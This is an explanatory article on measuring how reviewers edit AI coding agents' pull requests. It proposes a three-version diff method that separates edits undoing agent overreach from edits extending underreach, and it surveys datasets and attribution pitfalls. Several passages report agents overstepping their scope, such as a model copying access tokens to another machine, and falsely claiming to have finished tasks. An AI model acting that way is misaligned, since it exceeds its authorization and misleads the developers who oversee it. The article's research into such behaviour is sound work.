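# Separating reviewer edits to AI-written code into deletions and additions

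## What reviewers change before merging an agent's code

A coding agent is an AI system that carries out a whole programming task, from reading the request to submitting code changes. On most software projects, the agent submits its changes as a pull request, a proposal that other people can review, edit, and then reject or merge into the product. Reviewers often edit an agent's code before merging it, and their edits show where the agent's work differed from what they wanted.

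Some reviewer edits delete things the agent wrote, and others add things it left out. Deletions may indicate that the agent did more than the request called for, and additions that it did less. If so, anyone with access to a project's history could measure how closely agents keep to their assignments, without interviewing developers or staging tests. No published study appears to have validated this hypothesis, and the evidence for and against it comes from research done for other purposes.

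### One pull request from request to merge

For example, the maintainer of a small website might open an issue, or written description of a problem, on the code-hosting site GitHub, saying that the sign-up page crashes when a visitor leaves the email field empty and should show an error message instead. The maintainer can then assign the issue to an agent, much as they would to a colleague.

The agent starts a branch, a separate copy of the project where its work cannot affect the main copy. It reads the code, writes a fix and saves it as a commit, a snapshot of the project that records who made it and why. Then it opens a pull request, which is a request to merge the branch into the main copy. GitHub describes the same steps for people, with review and discussion after the pull request is opened.

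A reviewer, usually someone with a say over what enters the project, then looks mostly at the diff, a list of the differences between two versions of the code, with a minus sign before each removed line and a plus sign before each added one. Changes in different parts of a file appear as separate blocks called hunks. Suppose the agent's diff has two hunks. One adds the check for an empty email, and the other adds code that logs the network address of everyone who tries to sign up. The reviewer keeps the check, deletes the logging, saves that deletion as a new commit on the branch, and merges the branch.

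There are three versions of the code to compare. The base version, which still crashes, is the code before the agent's change. The agent version is the code the agent submitted, with the check and the logging. The merged version is the code that was merged, with only the check. Comparing base with agent shows what the agent changed, and comparing agent with merged shows what changed during review.

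### Too much and too little, measured against the request

Overreach means the agent changed something the request did not call for, and underreach means it left out something the request did call for. A two-line example of each shows why whether a reviewer deletes or adds code might reveal which one occurred.

The request is to show an error when the email field is empty. The agent submits these lines, and the reviewer deletes the logging call:

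```
if email == "": show_error("Please enter an email address")
log_attempt(visitor_address)
```

In another project, the request is to show an error when the email or the password field is empty. The agent submits only the email check, and the reviewer adds the password check beneath it:

```
if email == "": show_error("Please enter an email address")
if password == "": show_error("Please enter a password")
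```

The deletion suggests overreach because nobody had asked for a log, while the addition suggests underreach because the password check had been requested. Both inferences depend on the request, which the diff does not contain. Exceptions are also easy to find. For example, if a reviewer deletes an old line that the agent should have deleted, that deletion indicates underreach.

Neither term describes the quality of the code. The logging line may be flawless and still be overreach. An email check that crashes on some unusual address is a bug, but the agent may have attempted exactly what the maintainer asked for. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) separated overreach from bugs in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, a study of 20,574 real working sessions between developers and agents. They used a language model to extract 16,118 episodes in which a developer visibly pushed back, then labelled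 what had gone wrong. "Self-initiated overreach", meaning actions beyond the stated scope, appeared in 10.20% of episodes and faulty implementation in 17.82%, though an episode could carry several labels. Two human annotators agreed exactly on the type of problem in 79% of a sample, so people can draw such distinctions fairly consistently, though some cases remain arguable.

Other researchers make the same distinction and call the behaviour overeagerness. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats cases where an agent given a harmless request does more than it was asked to do as a problem of authorization rather than capability. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) describes an overeager agent as one that goes beyond what a reasonable user would expect while still pursuing the user's goal, which separates overeagerness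 from sabotage. Lim and Neo cite recent reports by Anthropic, OpenAI and Moonshot AI of such behaviour in their own models, so the problem has persisted beyond the weaker agents of 2025.

These studies cover a wider range of overreach than edits to pull requests, which can reveal it only when it changes files. Lim and Neo include a case in which an OpenAI model copied access tokens to another machine to restart a stalled job. An action like that can leave the code unchanged, so a reviewer reading the diff would have nothing to delete.

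Agents also overstep more often when the request leaves their permissions unstated. Qu and colleagues ran Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on paired scenarios that differed in whether the prompt said what the agent was allowed to do. The agent overstepped in 17.1% of the scenarios without stated permissions and in none of those with them. Tang and colleagues found that 39.29% of their overreach episodes also involved a misreading of what the developer wanted. Real requests tend to be short, so when an agent oversteps, the developer often hasn't stated the limit it crossed.

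Underreach has had less attention. Tang and colleagues have no category for requested work that the agent left out, although they count a false claim to have finished as inaccurate self-reporting. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026) has the nearest equivalent in research on pull requests, a label for incomplete implementations, which it applies to rejected submissions that lacked required logic.

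### What a dissatisfied reviewer can do

A reviewer who dislikes an agent's change can edit it, ask the agent to revise it, accept it anyway, or reject it. Only editing leaves a record of the reviewer's own correction.

GitHub's guide to reviewing its own agent's work, *Review output from Copilot*, gives reviewers two ways to get changes made. They can mention Copilot in a comment, or push commits directly to its branch. Copilot responds to a comment by pushing new commits, by default to the same branch. The two routes can look alike at a glance because both add commits to the pull request after the first. *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) gives a real example of the comment route, in which Copilot took on an issue and opened a pull request, a person pointed out a problem in the code, and Copilot wrote the fix in a follow-up commit.

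Watanabe, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, examined 567 pull requests made with Claude Code, of which projects merged 475. Of the 214 that changed between submission and merge, 88 (41.1%) had revision commits naming Claude as co-author. Counting every later commit as a human edit would therefore attribute a good deal of Claude's work to humans.

A reviewer who accepts a change despite reservations leaves no edits to count, so an unedited merge might mean that the code was right, that the reviewer's reservations were too small to act on, or that nobody looked closely. Somewhat more than half of the merged pull requests in the Watanabe sample went in as a single commit, and we can't tell from the commit history whether their reviewers were satisfied or too busy to look closely.

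Evidence is also lost when a pull request is rejected, because there is no merged version to show what was excessive or missing. Ehsani and colleagues set out to label 600 rejected agent pull requests by their main reason for failing, but only 562 were still accessible. Maintainers rejected 24 as unwanted features, a category that includes excessive changes, and 15 as incomplete. Both excessive and incomplete work therefore occur among the rejected pull requests, but the counts are too small and the categories too loose to show which is more common. The largest group, 228, closed with no meaningful human involvement. The worst overreach plausibly ends up among rejected pull requests. In the Watanabe sample, one maintainer closed a large submission in favour of "smaller, more focused PRs", and trimming it by hand would presumably have been more trouble than starting again.

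Which response reviewers choose may depend on whether the agent did too much or too little. Among episodes whose endings Tang and colleagues could see, the developer took over in 5.52% overall and in 13.33% of those involving overreach, the highest rate for any problem they tracked. They suggest that people find it easier to click undo than to describe a rollback to the agent. If reviewers of pull requests behave the same way, they would delete surplus code themselves and more often ask the agent to add missing code, so a count of human edits would overstate overreach relative to underreach. This is a guess based on chat sessions, and only 9.33% of the episodes had a visible ending. The logs also don't show fixes that developers made without mentioning them.

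### Why direction matters

Researchers usually measure how much people revise agents' code by adding insertions and deletions together, as Ehsani and colleagues do for changes made during review. Watanabe and colleagues found that, in revised Claude Code pull requests, the number of lines changed in revision was a median of 94.3% of the number changed in the original submission. A pull request could reach that figure because its reviewer threw out nearly everything Claude wrote, or because the reviewer kept all of it and wrote nearly as much again. Watanabe and colleagues also reported added and deleted lines separately, which helps a little, but a count of deleted lines doesn't show whether Claude wrote them or they were already in the project.

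An agent's developer would want to know whether reviewers mostly deleted code or added it, because the remedies are opposite. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, a guide for its Claude models, warns that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 tend to create extra files and build in flexibility that nobody requested. It recommends telling them to "only make changes that are directly requested or clearly necessary". For agents that do too little, the guide provides one instruction to make changes by default rather than only suggest them, and another to finish tasks fully even when working memory is running short.

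Telling an agent that already leaves work undone to keep its changes minimal would presumably make matters worse. A prompt can also overcorrect. Anthropic cautions that forceful prompts, written because earlier models used their tools too rarely, may now make Opus 4.5 and 4.6 use them too often. If an agent went from omitting needed code to adding unwanted code, a single score for "amount edited" could stay the same, because reviewers might delete as many lines as they previously had to add.

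### AIDev, the dataset behind much of the evidence

Much of the research on agents' pull requests uses AIDev, a public dataset that Li and colleagues collected from GitHub. It holds 932,791 pull requests by five agents, from 116,211 repositories (a repository stores one project's code and history), and ends on 1 August 2025. Some studies give a smaller total because they use an earlier release of 456,535 pull requests, which the same three researchers described in *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025). The researchers identified the agents' work by traces the agents leave, which *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) lists as dedicated bot accounts, labels that the agents' platforms attach, and details in the commits.

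AIDev includes only basic facts about most of its pull requests, such as the title, description, dates and outcome. It has the detail needed to study edits for a subset of 33,596 pull requests from 2,807 repositories with more than 100 stars (bookmarks by GitHub users). For this subset, it includes 88,576 commits, the changes each commit made to each file, reviewers' verdicts and comments, and a timeline of events.

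| Agent | Pull requests in the subset | Share merged |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 21,799 | 82.59% |
| GitHub Copilot | 4,970 | 43.04% |
| Devin | 4,827 | 53.76% |
| Cursor | 1,541 | 65.22% |
| Claude Code | 459 | 59.04% |

Ehsani and colleagues calculated merge rates that differ widely between agents, so a study of edits before merging would include more than four-fifths of Codex's submissions but fewer than half of Copilot's. Codex also accounts for about 65% of the pull requests in the subset, all from the first eleven weeks after OpenAI released it on 16 May 2025.

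The more serious gap for judging overreach and underreach is that the data usually lacks a record of what the agent was asked to do. The subset has 4,923 links between pull requests and issues, so at most about 15% of its pull requests come with a linked issue stating what somebody wanted. AIDev also omits the conversations in which developers instructed their agents, as Leith (2026) points out in *Between the Commits*. For pull requests without a linked issue, a researcher has to infer the request from the title and description, which the agent may have written.

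Leith also complains that the collection is old. It ends before November 2025, when Claude Opus 4.5 became the first model to pass 80% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, and agents have improved a lot since. Researchers still use it, and *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) drew its sample from AIDev as late as October 2026. AIDev's numbers describe how reviewers treated the agents of mid-2025. The mix of errors has also been shifting. Tang and colleagues found that between February 2025 and April 2026, overreach and faulty code shrank as shares of developers' complaints, while violations of explicit instructions grew.

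## Finding which edits a person made

Attribution means deciding whether a person, an agent or another tool made a given edit. It is easy in the sign-up example, where the reviewer deleted the logging call and committed the deletion under their own name. It gets harder if the reviewer tells the agent to delete the call, or if the agent runs on the reviewer's laptop and commits under the reviewer's name. Attribution mistakes carry over into every later count.

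### Listing the edits between submission and merge

A researcher first locates the three versions in the project's history. The base version is the commit where the agent's branch split from the main copy. The current main copy can't replace it, because colleagues keep merging other work into it, and anything they added after the split would look like code the agent had deleted. For the same reason, the merged version should be the last state of the branch before the merge, rather than the main copy afterwards.

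Choosing the agent version takes more judgment. Copilot's pull requests often open with a commit labelled "Initial plan" that contains no code, so the state at opening can't always serve as the agent version. A sensible choice is the agent's last commit before a person first comments or pushes a change. Using the agent's last commit of all would count revisions that the reviewer had demanded as part of the original submission.

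The next step is to list the commits between the agent version and the merged version and label each with its author. Reviewers often update a branch by merging the main copy into it, which creates a merge commit that carries the reviewer's name but contains other people's work. These commits are easy to find because Git records two parents for each. *Agent or Human?* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2026) excluded all of them from a study of 7.8 million commits. Excluding them can miss a few edits, because a reviewer who resolves a conflict may change the agent's code inside the merge commit.

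Formatters, which tidy spacing and punctuation, cause a similar problem. Some run automatically under their own accounts, but if a reviewer runs one by hand, its changes are recorded under the reviewer's name. The best check is probably to run the same formatter on the agent's version and see whether the difference disappears.

Bots are hard to filter out because some use ordinary user accounts. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, checked the pull requests labeled as human in AIDev and removed 1,044 of 6,618 because bots or agents had created them. They also found 588 comments on agents' pull requests that looked human but came from automated accounts. They searched for suspicious usernames and then inspected each account by hand, which is slow but hard to avoid.

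### What squashes, rebases and force-pushes destroy

Many projects use a squash merge, which combines all of a branch's commits into one on the main copy. In the sign-up example, that single commit would contain only the email check. It would not show the logging call, its deletion, or that two parties had worked on the branch. GitHub keeps the original commits on the pull request's page, so a researcher should collect them there.

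Studies that collect commits from elsewhere face this problem on a large scale. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) starts from 7,786,771 commits that credit Claude as co-author and discards 1.6 million with no author login, mostly bots and leftovers of squash merges. Horikawa and colleagues collected from main copies and kept squashed commits, which they acknowledge can each mix human and agent work.

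A rebase replays a branch's commits on top of a newer version of the main branch. It usually keeps the author names but gives every commit a new identifier, so a researcher who matches commits by identifier may mistake the agent's original work for new work.

A force-push overwrites the branch's history on GitHub and can hide a human edit. Suppose the reviewer deletes the logging call by amending the agent's commit and then force-pushes. Git still lists the agent as the author and lists the reviewer only as the committer, the person who last saved the commit. The original commit, which contained the logging call, is no longer in the branch. GitHub's timeline still shows the force-push, so a researcher who can't recover the original commit can at least mark the pull request as unknown.

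### The marks that agents leave

Researchers recognise agents mainly by the account that made a commit, the prefix of the branch name, and the co-author trailer, a line at the end of a commit message that credits an additional author. The table below combines the pull request searches from *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (Cynthia, Das and Roy, 2026) with the rules that Horikawa and colleagues applied to single commits.

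| Agent | Mark on the pull request | Mark on the commit |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | Branch name starts with `copilot/` | Author account `Copilot` |
| Cursor | Branch name starts with `cursor/` | Author account `cursoragent` |
| Claude Code | Text includes `Co-Authored-By: Claude` | The same trailer in the commit message |
| OpenAI Codex | Branch name starts with `codex/` | No reliable mark |

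A branch prefix shows only who started the branch. If a reviewer pushes ten commits to a `copilot/` branch, those commits fall under the same prefix as the agent's, so separating the reviewer's edits from the agent's requires marks on the commits.

Codex leaves almost none of those marks. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) reports that it commits under the developer's own GitHub login and that fewer than 2% of its commits carry any marker. The paper leaves Codex out of its commit-level results, which excludes 2,834 of 6,774 merged pull requests. Horikawa and colleagues also excluded Codex. Cynthia and colleagues kept it, relying on a "Codex" label in the pull request's events, and attributed to developers every commit that matched none of their rules. Their estimate that developers modified about a quarter of accepted pull requests depends on that default, so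 some of those modifications could be an agent revising its own work.

Marks on other agents' commits are optional. Horikawa and colleagues note that users can replace Claude Code's credit line with any text and turn off Cursor's trailer, and that the default for crediting Copilot in Microsoft's Visual Studio Code editor changed in three consecutive releases. A drop in marked commits between two months might therefore reflect a new default setting.

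Sometimes nobody can determine whether a person or an AI wrote the code. Horikawa and colleagues describe a pull request to an open-source media player that changed 95 files, added 8,770 lines and had no agent signature. The maintainer closed it as probably AI-generated, while the contributor said AI had only supplied autocompletion. The usual rules would count the whole pull request as human-written.

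Missing marks inflate the count of human edits, so Horikawa and colleagues advise treating signature-based counts as a lower bound on agent activity. The co-author trailer can cause the opposite error. It records only that Claude contributed to a commit, so if a reviewer rewrote half of Claude's change by hand before committing it, the commit would still carry Claude's name.

### A project where the true author is known

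To measure how often these rules fail, a researcher needs a project whose authorship is known independently of Git. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\*=RE* (Lu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes one. The team used agents to translate part of the proof of MIP\* = RE, a theorem about quantum computing, into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Language models wrote all 126,367 lines of the resulting library. The humans set goals, resolved discrepancies between the code and the published proof, and checked the final statements.

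Lu and colleagues audited the 2,778 commits behind the library and found 2,314 (83.3%) under human accounts in Git and 464 under accounts named after agents. Of the commits under human accounts, 324 had trailers naming an agent as co-author. Any rule based on accounts and trailers would have classed the other 1,990, or 71.6% of all commits, as human work.

This happened because, early in the project, agents ran in terminals on the researchers' own computers and used whatever Git credentials were stored there. The team set up separate agent accounts and trailers only later. Agents also posted 782 replies to line-by-line review comments under the developers' accounts, so a study of the discussion would have attributed those replies to people.

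The error rate is surely far below 71.6% in ordinary projects, where people do write code. But people commonly run agents locally under their own credentials, and an outsider could not have detected the errors from the commits alone.

### Detecting agents without signatures

If signatures are unreliable, a model might recognise an agent's commits by their content. Horikawa and colleagues tested this on commits from 1,226 projects. They used signatures to label commits by five agents, removed the signatures, and trained several detectors to tell whether an agent or a person had made each commit. The detectors were then tested on projects they had not seen.

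The best detector used the words in the commit message and the changed code. Given a random agent commit and a random human commit, it ranked the agent's higher 85.9% of the time (an AUC, or area under the curve, of 0.859, where 0.5 is chance). However, agents made only 5.9% of the commits in the test, and at that share only about a third of the commits it flagged were an agent's (a precision of 0.332). In 1,000 commits, it would flag about 88, of which 29 would be an agent's and 59 a human's, and it would miss another 30 agent commits.

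Most of the signal came from how agents describe their changes. In a typical project, Claude Code's median commit message was 73 words long, compared with 10 for people. A detector that saw only the code scored 0.716. That fell to 0.533, barely better than guessing, when Horikawa and colleagues compared Claude Code's commits with human commits of similar size from the same project and month. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, given 16 labelled examples, roughly matched the simpler detectors, so using a much stronger model did not solve the problem.

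These figures describe whole projects, and an agent's own pull request contains a much larger share of agent commits. If half the commits after submission were the agent's and the detector's error rates stayed the same, its precision would rise to about 89%. It would still miss half of the agent's commits, so about a third of the commits it labeled as human would be the agent's. The detector would probably do worse than this in practice, because revisions during review tend to be small, and small changes with short messages contain little evidence of who wrote them.

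*Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (Ghaleb, 2026) reports a much higher F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 97.2% on 33,580 pull requests from AIDev. But agents had submitted all of those pull requests, and the classifier only had to identify which of five agents had submitted each one. It could not attribute a pull request to a person, and it labelled whole pull requests rather than the commits inside them. The score is also an average that depends heavily on Codex, the largest group in AIDev. The classifier identified only 57% of Claude Code's pull requests and mistook many of the rest for Devin's. Fingerprinting could help to check which agent opened a pull request, but it can't separate a reviewer's edits from the agent's.

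### When a person decides and the agent types

Even a perfect record of who typed each line would not identify every edit a reviewer decided on. A reviewer who deletes the logging call and one who comments "@copilot remove the logging" have made the same judgment about the agent's work, but in the second case Copilot commits the deletion.

Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, offer the best evidence of how often each happens. They took closed agent pull requests from AIDev projects with at least 500 stars, dropped those that only bots had reviewed, and inspected 717 by hand, with two annotators labelling each independently. In 28 of the 364 merged pull requests (7.7%), a reviewer gave feedback and the agent alone made the revisions. In another 28 (7.7%), a reviewer pushed commits before the merge. The annotators saw neither in 288 (79.1%)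 and couldn't tell in 20 (5.5%).

| Agent | Merged, inspected | Feedback, then agent revisions | Reviewer commits | Neither | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 167 | 0 | 1 | 165 | 1 |
| Devin | 107 | 14 | 11 | 74 | 8 |
| GitHub Copilot | 49 | 13 | 16 | 11 | 9 |
| Cursor | 33 | 1 | 0 | 30 | 2 |
| Claude Code | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 |

A study that counted only the edits reviewers typed themselves would have missed half of the pull requests in which a person visibly corrected the agent. The omission would also be uneven across agents, since Copilot and Devin account for 54 of the 56 cases. Codex's near-zero count is hard to interpret. Its users may have requested revisions in a private session before submitting. Codex also commits under its users' logins, so some of their later edits may be indistinguishable from its own.

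According to Peralta and colleagues, the interventions commonly dealt with missing tests, the configuration of automated checks, or the project's own conventions, and less often with whether the core of the change worked, though they give no counts. In one example, a reviewer of a Copilot pull request in GitHub's `primer/view_components` project made the corrections personally and merged it without asking Copilot for anything more. Of the 353 rejected pull requests in the sample, the annotators traced 126 to a failure by the agent and 110 to workflow issues, such as duplicate or abandoned work. They found no reason for the other 117.

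The hand count also shows that automatic labels can mislead. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues started from a set of merged pull requests with the same filters and total (6,774) and labelled commits by rule. Leaving out Codex, they found at least one commit without an agent's mark in 45.9% of the pull requests. In the sample that Peralta and colleagues inspected, also leaving out Codex, reviewers had pushed commits in 27 of 197 (13.7%). Some of the gap may come from the samples, but much of it is presumably unsigned agent work, updates from the main copy, and commits by the developer who launched the agent, none of which are reviewer corrections.

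Review comments also indicate how much people correct code by instructing the agent. Duma and colleagues used text rules to classify human comments, counting a comment as steering when it paired an agent's name with a command such as "fix" or "update". In projects that had pull requests from both agents and people, steering made up 25.9% of human comments on the agents' pull requests, compared with 1.6% on those by people. The figure is only a rough guide to instructed edits, because the rules also count commands to AI reviewers such as CodeRabbit, even though these commands may not lead to a code change, and miss requests that don't name an agent, such as "please remove this".

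Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that agents made an average of 87.4% of the commits in 123 follow-up fixes, compared with 78.8% across all merged pull requests by the same four agents. The 87.4% is not a measure of how much of the editing during review agents do. The fixes are separate pull requests that agents opened to repair changes that had already been merged, so somebody had already chosen to give the repair to an agent. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues also describe the commits as arriving between the first push and the merge, but the median Devin fix consisted of a single commit, so the count appears to include each fix's original submission.

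For measuring overreach and underreach, who decided on an edit matters more than who typed it. A researcher could label each edit with both, and report separately the edits that agents made on instruction. That requires linking an agent's commit to the comment that prompted it, and checking that a person wrote the comment. AI tools were the only reviewers of 58.8% of the reviewed agent pull requests that Duma and colleagues studied, so an agent's revision will often be a response to an AI tool's comment.

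### Records made while the code is written

A commit has one main author, even if several people or agents contributed to it. Suppose a reviewer deletes a logging call by hand, asks an agent to write a test, and commits both changes together. Neither the reviewer's name nor the agent's would be correct for the whole commit. Separating their edits requires recording them as they happen.

Git AI, a tool that is now part of OpenAI, has coding agents report each time they write or modify code, rather than guessing which code looks machine-made. When the developer commits, Git AI stores a note alongside the commit that links every AI-written line to the agent, model and session that produced it. It also preserves these notes through a squash or a rebase. After a rebase, it replays the new commits in order and matches their lines to the original records. This description comes from Git AI's developers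 and does not include a measured error rate.

Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026) is a draft format for such records, intended to work across different companies' tools. Each record ties a range of lines to a conversation and to a contributor, which can be human, AI, mixed or unknown. An optional content hash, a short code computed from the text, helps track lines that move. The "unknown" category is better than counting everything unmarked as human. "Mixed" is less useful here because it covers both AI code that a person edited and human code that an AI edited. The draft lets implementers decide how to handle rebases and merge commits. The consultancy Thoughtworks, in its own *Agent Trace* (April 2026), reported early interest from teams and rated the format "Assess". It noted that Git's existing tools can show that a line changed but not whether a person or an AI changed it.

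Labels on lines can't show who deleted a line, because the deleted line isn't in the merged version to be labeled. This limitation matters for overreach. A record of the agent version can show that an agent wrote the logging call, but identifying who removed it requires a log of the edits.

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) contains logs of almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 public projects whose developers chose to install a logging tool. The dataset links what the agent wrote to what the developer committed. In 33.9% of sessions, the person and the agent both contributed to the committed code, so a single author label can easily be wrong.

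Overall, 59.4% of the code that agents produced survived into a commit. People deleted 29.8%, the agents overwrote 8.1% themselves, and people overwrote the remaining part, just under 3%, with their own code. According to Baumann and colleagues, the agents' overwrites typically came after the user had objected and told the agent to try again, so people decided on much of that 8.1% even though the agents made the changes. Commit metadata would not show any of these edits, because they happened before the code was committed.

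For the same reason, these percentages can't be used as estimates for review edits. They describe developers shaping code in a live session, where discarding an attempt takes little effort, and a reviewer sees only the code that remains. The developers are also early adopters who agreed to publish their logs, and about 69% of the data comes from Claude Code. Still, if the same kind of logging continued until the merge, it would show who made each deletion and addition during review, and often the instruction that led to it.

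## Giving each edit a direction by comparing three versions

After identifying a reviewer's edits, a researcher can sort them most quickly by the plus and minus signs in the diff from the agent version to the merged version. This works for the deleted logging call and the added password check, but it can fail when the reviewer changes code that was in the project before the agent started.

Suppose the agent adds the email check to the sign-up page but also deletes an old line that limits how often a visitor can try to sign up. Nobody asked for that deletion, so the reviewer puts the line back. The reviewer's diff shows an addition, even though the agent did too much. In another case, an agent is asked to replace an old pop-up warning with a message on the page, but it adds the message and leaves the pop-up. The reviewer then removes the pop-up, so the diff shows a deletion even though the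 agent did too little. Recognizing these cases requires the base version, which already contained the sign-up limit in the first case and the pop-up in the second.

### Published counts that leave out the base version

*Who Writes the Docs in SE 3.0?* (Yamasaki, Joshua and colleagues, 2026) studied documentation changes in AIDev. For 119 files, the researchers compared the number of lines an agent added with the number the next human commit deleted. They took a high number of deletions relative to the agent's additions to mean that most of the agent's work had been removed. But in 17 of the files, the person deleted more lines than the agent had added, so some of the deleted lines must have come from somewhere else.

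The other 102 files have the same problem, though less visibly. A person who deleted ten lines after an agent added fifty may have removed ten of the agent's lines, ten old ones, or a mixture. Yamasaki and colleagues estimate that an average of 86.8% of the agent's added lines survived in files where its additions outnumbered the deletions. Their estimate counts every deleted line as the agent's, so the true average is at least that high.

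Additions are just as ambiguous. Cynthia and colleagues counted the lines that developers added and deleted after the agent's submission, without checking either against the base. In one of their examples, Copilot made eight commits that moved files and reorganised components, and a developer followed with 19 commits that added 1,154 lines and deleted 1,126. The developer's work included manually reverting one of Copilot's commits. Reverting a commit that moved code deletes the lines from their new place and adds them back in the old one, so it can raise both totals equally even though it only undoes earlier work. Cynthia and colleagues don't report how many of the lines came from the revert, so the similar totals don't show that Copilot did too much and too little to a similar extent.

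### One digit for each version

To separate deletions from additions, each line is marked 1 if it is present and 0 if it is absent in the base, agent and merged versions, in that order. The logging call is 010 because the project lacked it, the agent added it and the reviewer removed it. The password check is 001 because neither earlier version had it and the reviewer added it.

| Pattern | What happened to the line | Sign in the reviewer's diff | Class |
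|---|---|---|---|
| 010 | The agent added it and the reviewer removed it | − | Undone |
| 101 | The agent deleted it and the reviewer restored it | + | Undone |
| 001 | The reviewer added it, and neither earlier version had it | + | Extended |
| 110 | It was there from the start, the agent left it, and the reviewer removed it | − | Extended |
| 011 | The agent added it and the reviewer kept it | None | Agent's change kept |
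| 100 | The agent deleted it and the reviewer left it out | None | Agent's change kept |
| 111 | Nobody touched it | None | Unchanged |

The eighth combination, 000, would be a line that none of the versions contains, so it never comes up.

Each line's digits determine its class. The reviewer added or removed a line if its last two digits differ, which is true of only the first four patterns. The agent added or removed it if the first two digits differ. A line can only be present or absent, so if both the agent and the reviewer changed its state, the reviewer's change restored the original state and is an undoing edit. If only the reviewer changed it, the merged version differs from both earlier ones, and the change is an extending edit.

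This means comparing the merged version of the lines the reviewer edited with the base version. If they match, the reviewer undid something the agent had done; otherwise, the reviewer made a change beyond the agent's.

An edit that undoes part of the agent's change suggests overreach, because the reviewer decided the project was better off without that part. An edit that extends the change suggests underreach, because the reviewer continued where the agent had stopped. Restoring the sign-up limit therefore counts toward overreach even though the diff shows an addition, and removing the leftover pop-up counts toward underreach even though the diff shows a deletion. Both readings still have to be checked against the request.

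### Why replacements need a separate class

Suppose the agent sets a timeout of 30 seconds and the reviewer changes it to 10. Diffs treat a changed line as a deletion plus an addition, so the 30-second line appears only in the agent's version (010) and the 10-second line only in the reviewer's (001). A line-by-line count would record one undoing edit and one extending edit, even though the reviewer kept the timeout and disagreed only about its length.

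Most other rewrites don't cause this conflict. If the agent rewrote an old line and the reviewer changed it back, the patterns are 010 and 101, and both count as undoing. If the reviewer rewrote an old line that the agent had left alone, the patterns are 110 and 001, and both count as extending. The classes also conflict when a reviewer restores one old line in place of another (101 and 110), but this is presumably rare.

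A deleted line (010) next to an added line (001) may be a replacement or two unrelated edits. For example, a reviewer might delete a logging call and add a password check in the same spot. Someone therefore has to judge whether the new code does the job of the old. What a replacement implies about the agent's scope is also debatable, so it seems safest to count replacements separately from deletions and additions.

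### A worked example

Suppose someone asks an agent to add a timeout, a limit on how long a program waits for a reply from another server. The agent adds 20 lines for the timeout. It also adds 20 lines that retry failed requests, and deletes 15 lines that validate the replies. The reviewer makes five edits before merging:

| Reviewer's edit | Pattern | Reviewer's diff | Three-version count |
|---|---|---|---|
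| Removes the agent's 20 retry lines | 010 | 20 deletions | 20 undone |
| Restores the 15 validation lines | 101 | 15 additions | 15 undone |
| Adds 9 lines of tests | 001 | 9 additions | 9 extended |
| Removes 3 stale lines that the agent had left | 110 | 3 deletions | 3 extended |
| Replaces 2 of the timeout lines | 010 and 001 | 2 deletions, 2 additions | 2 replaced pairs |
| **Total** | | **25 deletions, 26 additions** | **35 undone, 12 extended, 2 replaced pairs** |

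Including the base version in the comparison shows that the reviewer undid nearly three times as many lines as they extended, although the raw count suggests they trimmed about as much as they added.

A direction index puts this balance into one number:

```
direction index = (undone − extended) / (undone + extended)
```

The index runs from −1, if every edit extends the agent's work, to +1, if every edit undoes it. Here the index is (35 − 12) / (35 + 12), or 0.49. The same formula applied to raw deletions and additions gives (25 − 26) / (25 + 26), or −0.02.

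Almost all of the difference comes from 18 lines, the 15 restored ones and the 3 stale ones. The raw count puts each of them on the wrong side, and moving a line to the other side changes the gap between the two totals by two. In general:

```
undone − extended = (deletions − additions) + 2 × (restored lines − removed leftovers)
```

For the timeout, that is −1 + 2 × (15 − 3), or 23. If a reviewer restored as many lines as they removed as leftovers, the errors would cancel, and the raw count would give the right balance despite misclassifying all of those lines. If reviewers restore more lines than they remove as leftovers, raw counts make agents' edits look more conservative than they are. The risk is greatest for agents that delete a lot of existing code, because an agent that only adds code leaves nothing to restore.

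Counting the replaced pairs would not change the numerator, because each pair would add one line to both totals. It would increase the denominator and pull the index toward zero. Counting the two timeout pairs as both undone and extended would lower the index from 0.49 to 0.45.

The index is also undefined for a pull request that nobody edited, and it ignores volume. A reviewer who extended nothing scores +1 whether they undid one line or a thousand. The index should therefore appear with the counts used to calculate it, and any comparison between agents also needs suitable denominators and weights.

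### Precedents in other fields and tools

The underlying comparison is not new, but the table, the rule and the index are constructed from set logic and are not a published standard. They assume that the researcher has matched lines correctly across the versions, which is difficult when code moves or a file is renamed.

The closest published method comes from research on grammar checkers. *Problems in Evaluating Grammatical Error Detection Systems*, by Chodorow, Dickinson and colleagues, compares a writer's text, a human annotator's correction of it, and the checker's output. If the writer and the annotator agree on a comma but the checker changes it, that is a false positive. If the annotator changes the comma but the checker leaves it alone, that is a false negative. For code, the base corresponds to the writer's text, the merged version to the annotator's, and the agent version to the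 checker's, so undoing edits correspond to false positives and extending edits to false negatives. When all three versions differ, Chodorow and colleagues count the failed correction as both a false positive and a false negative. Replacements would be counted the same way if they had no class of their own.

The analogy is weaker for lines that nobody edited, because a reviewer may leave a line alone without approving it, whereas the annotator's corrections are meant to be an answer key. Chodorow and colleagues also recommend publishing the raw counts, because summary scores can mislead when one outcome dominates. In one collection of essays, 13% of the prepositions were wrong, so a checker that never flagged anything would have been 87% accurate. Nearly all the lines in a software project are 111 (present in all three versions), so any agent that made a small change would get a high accuracy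 score, even if the change was bad.

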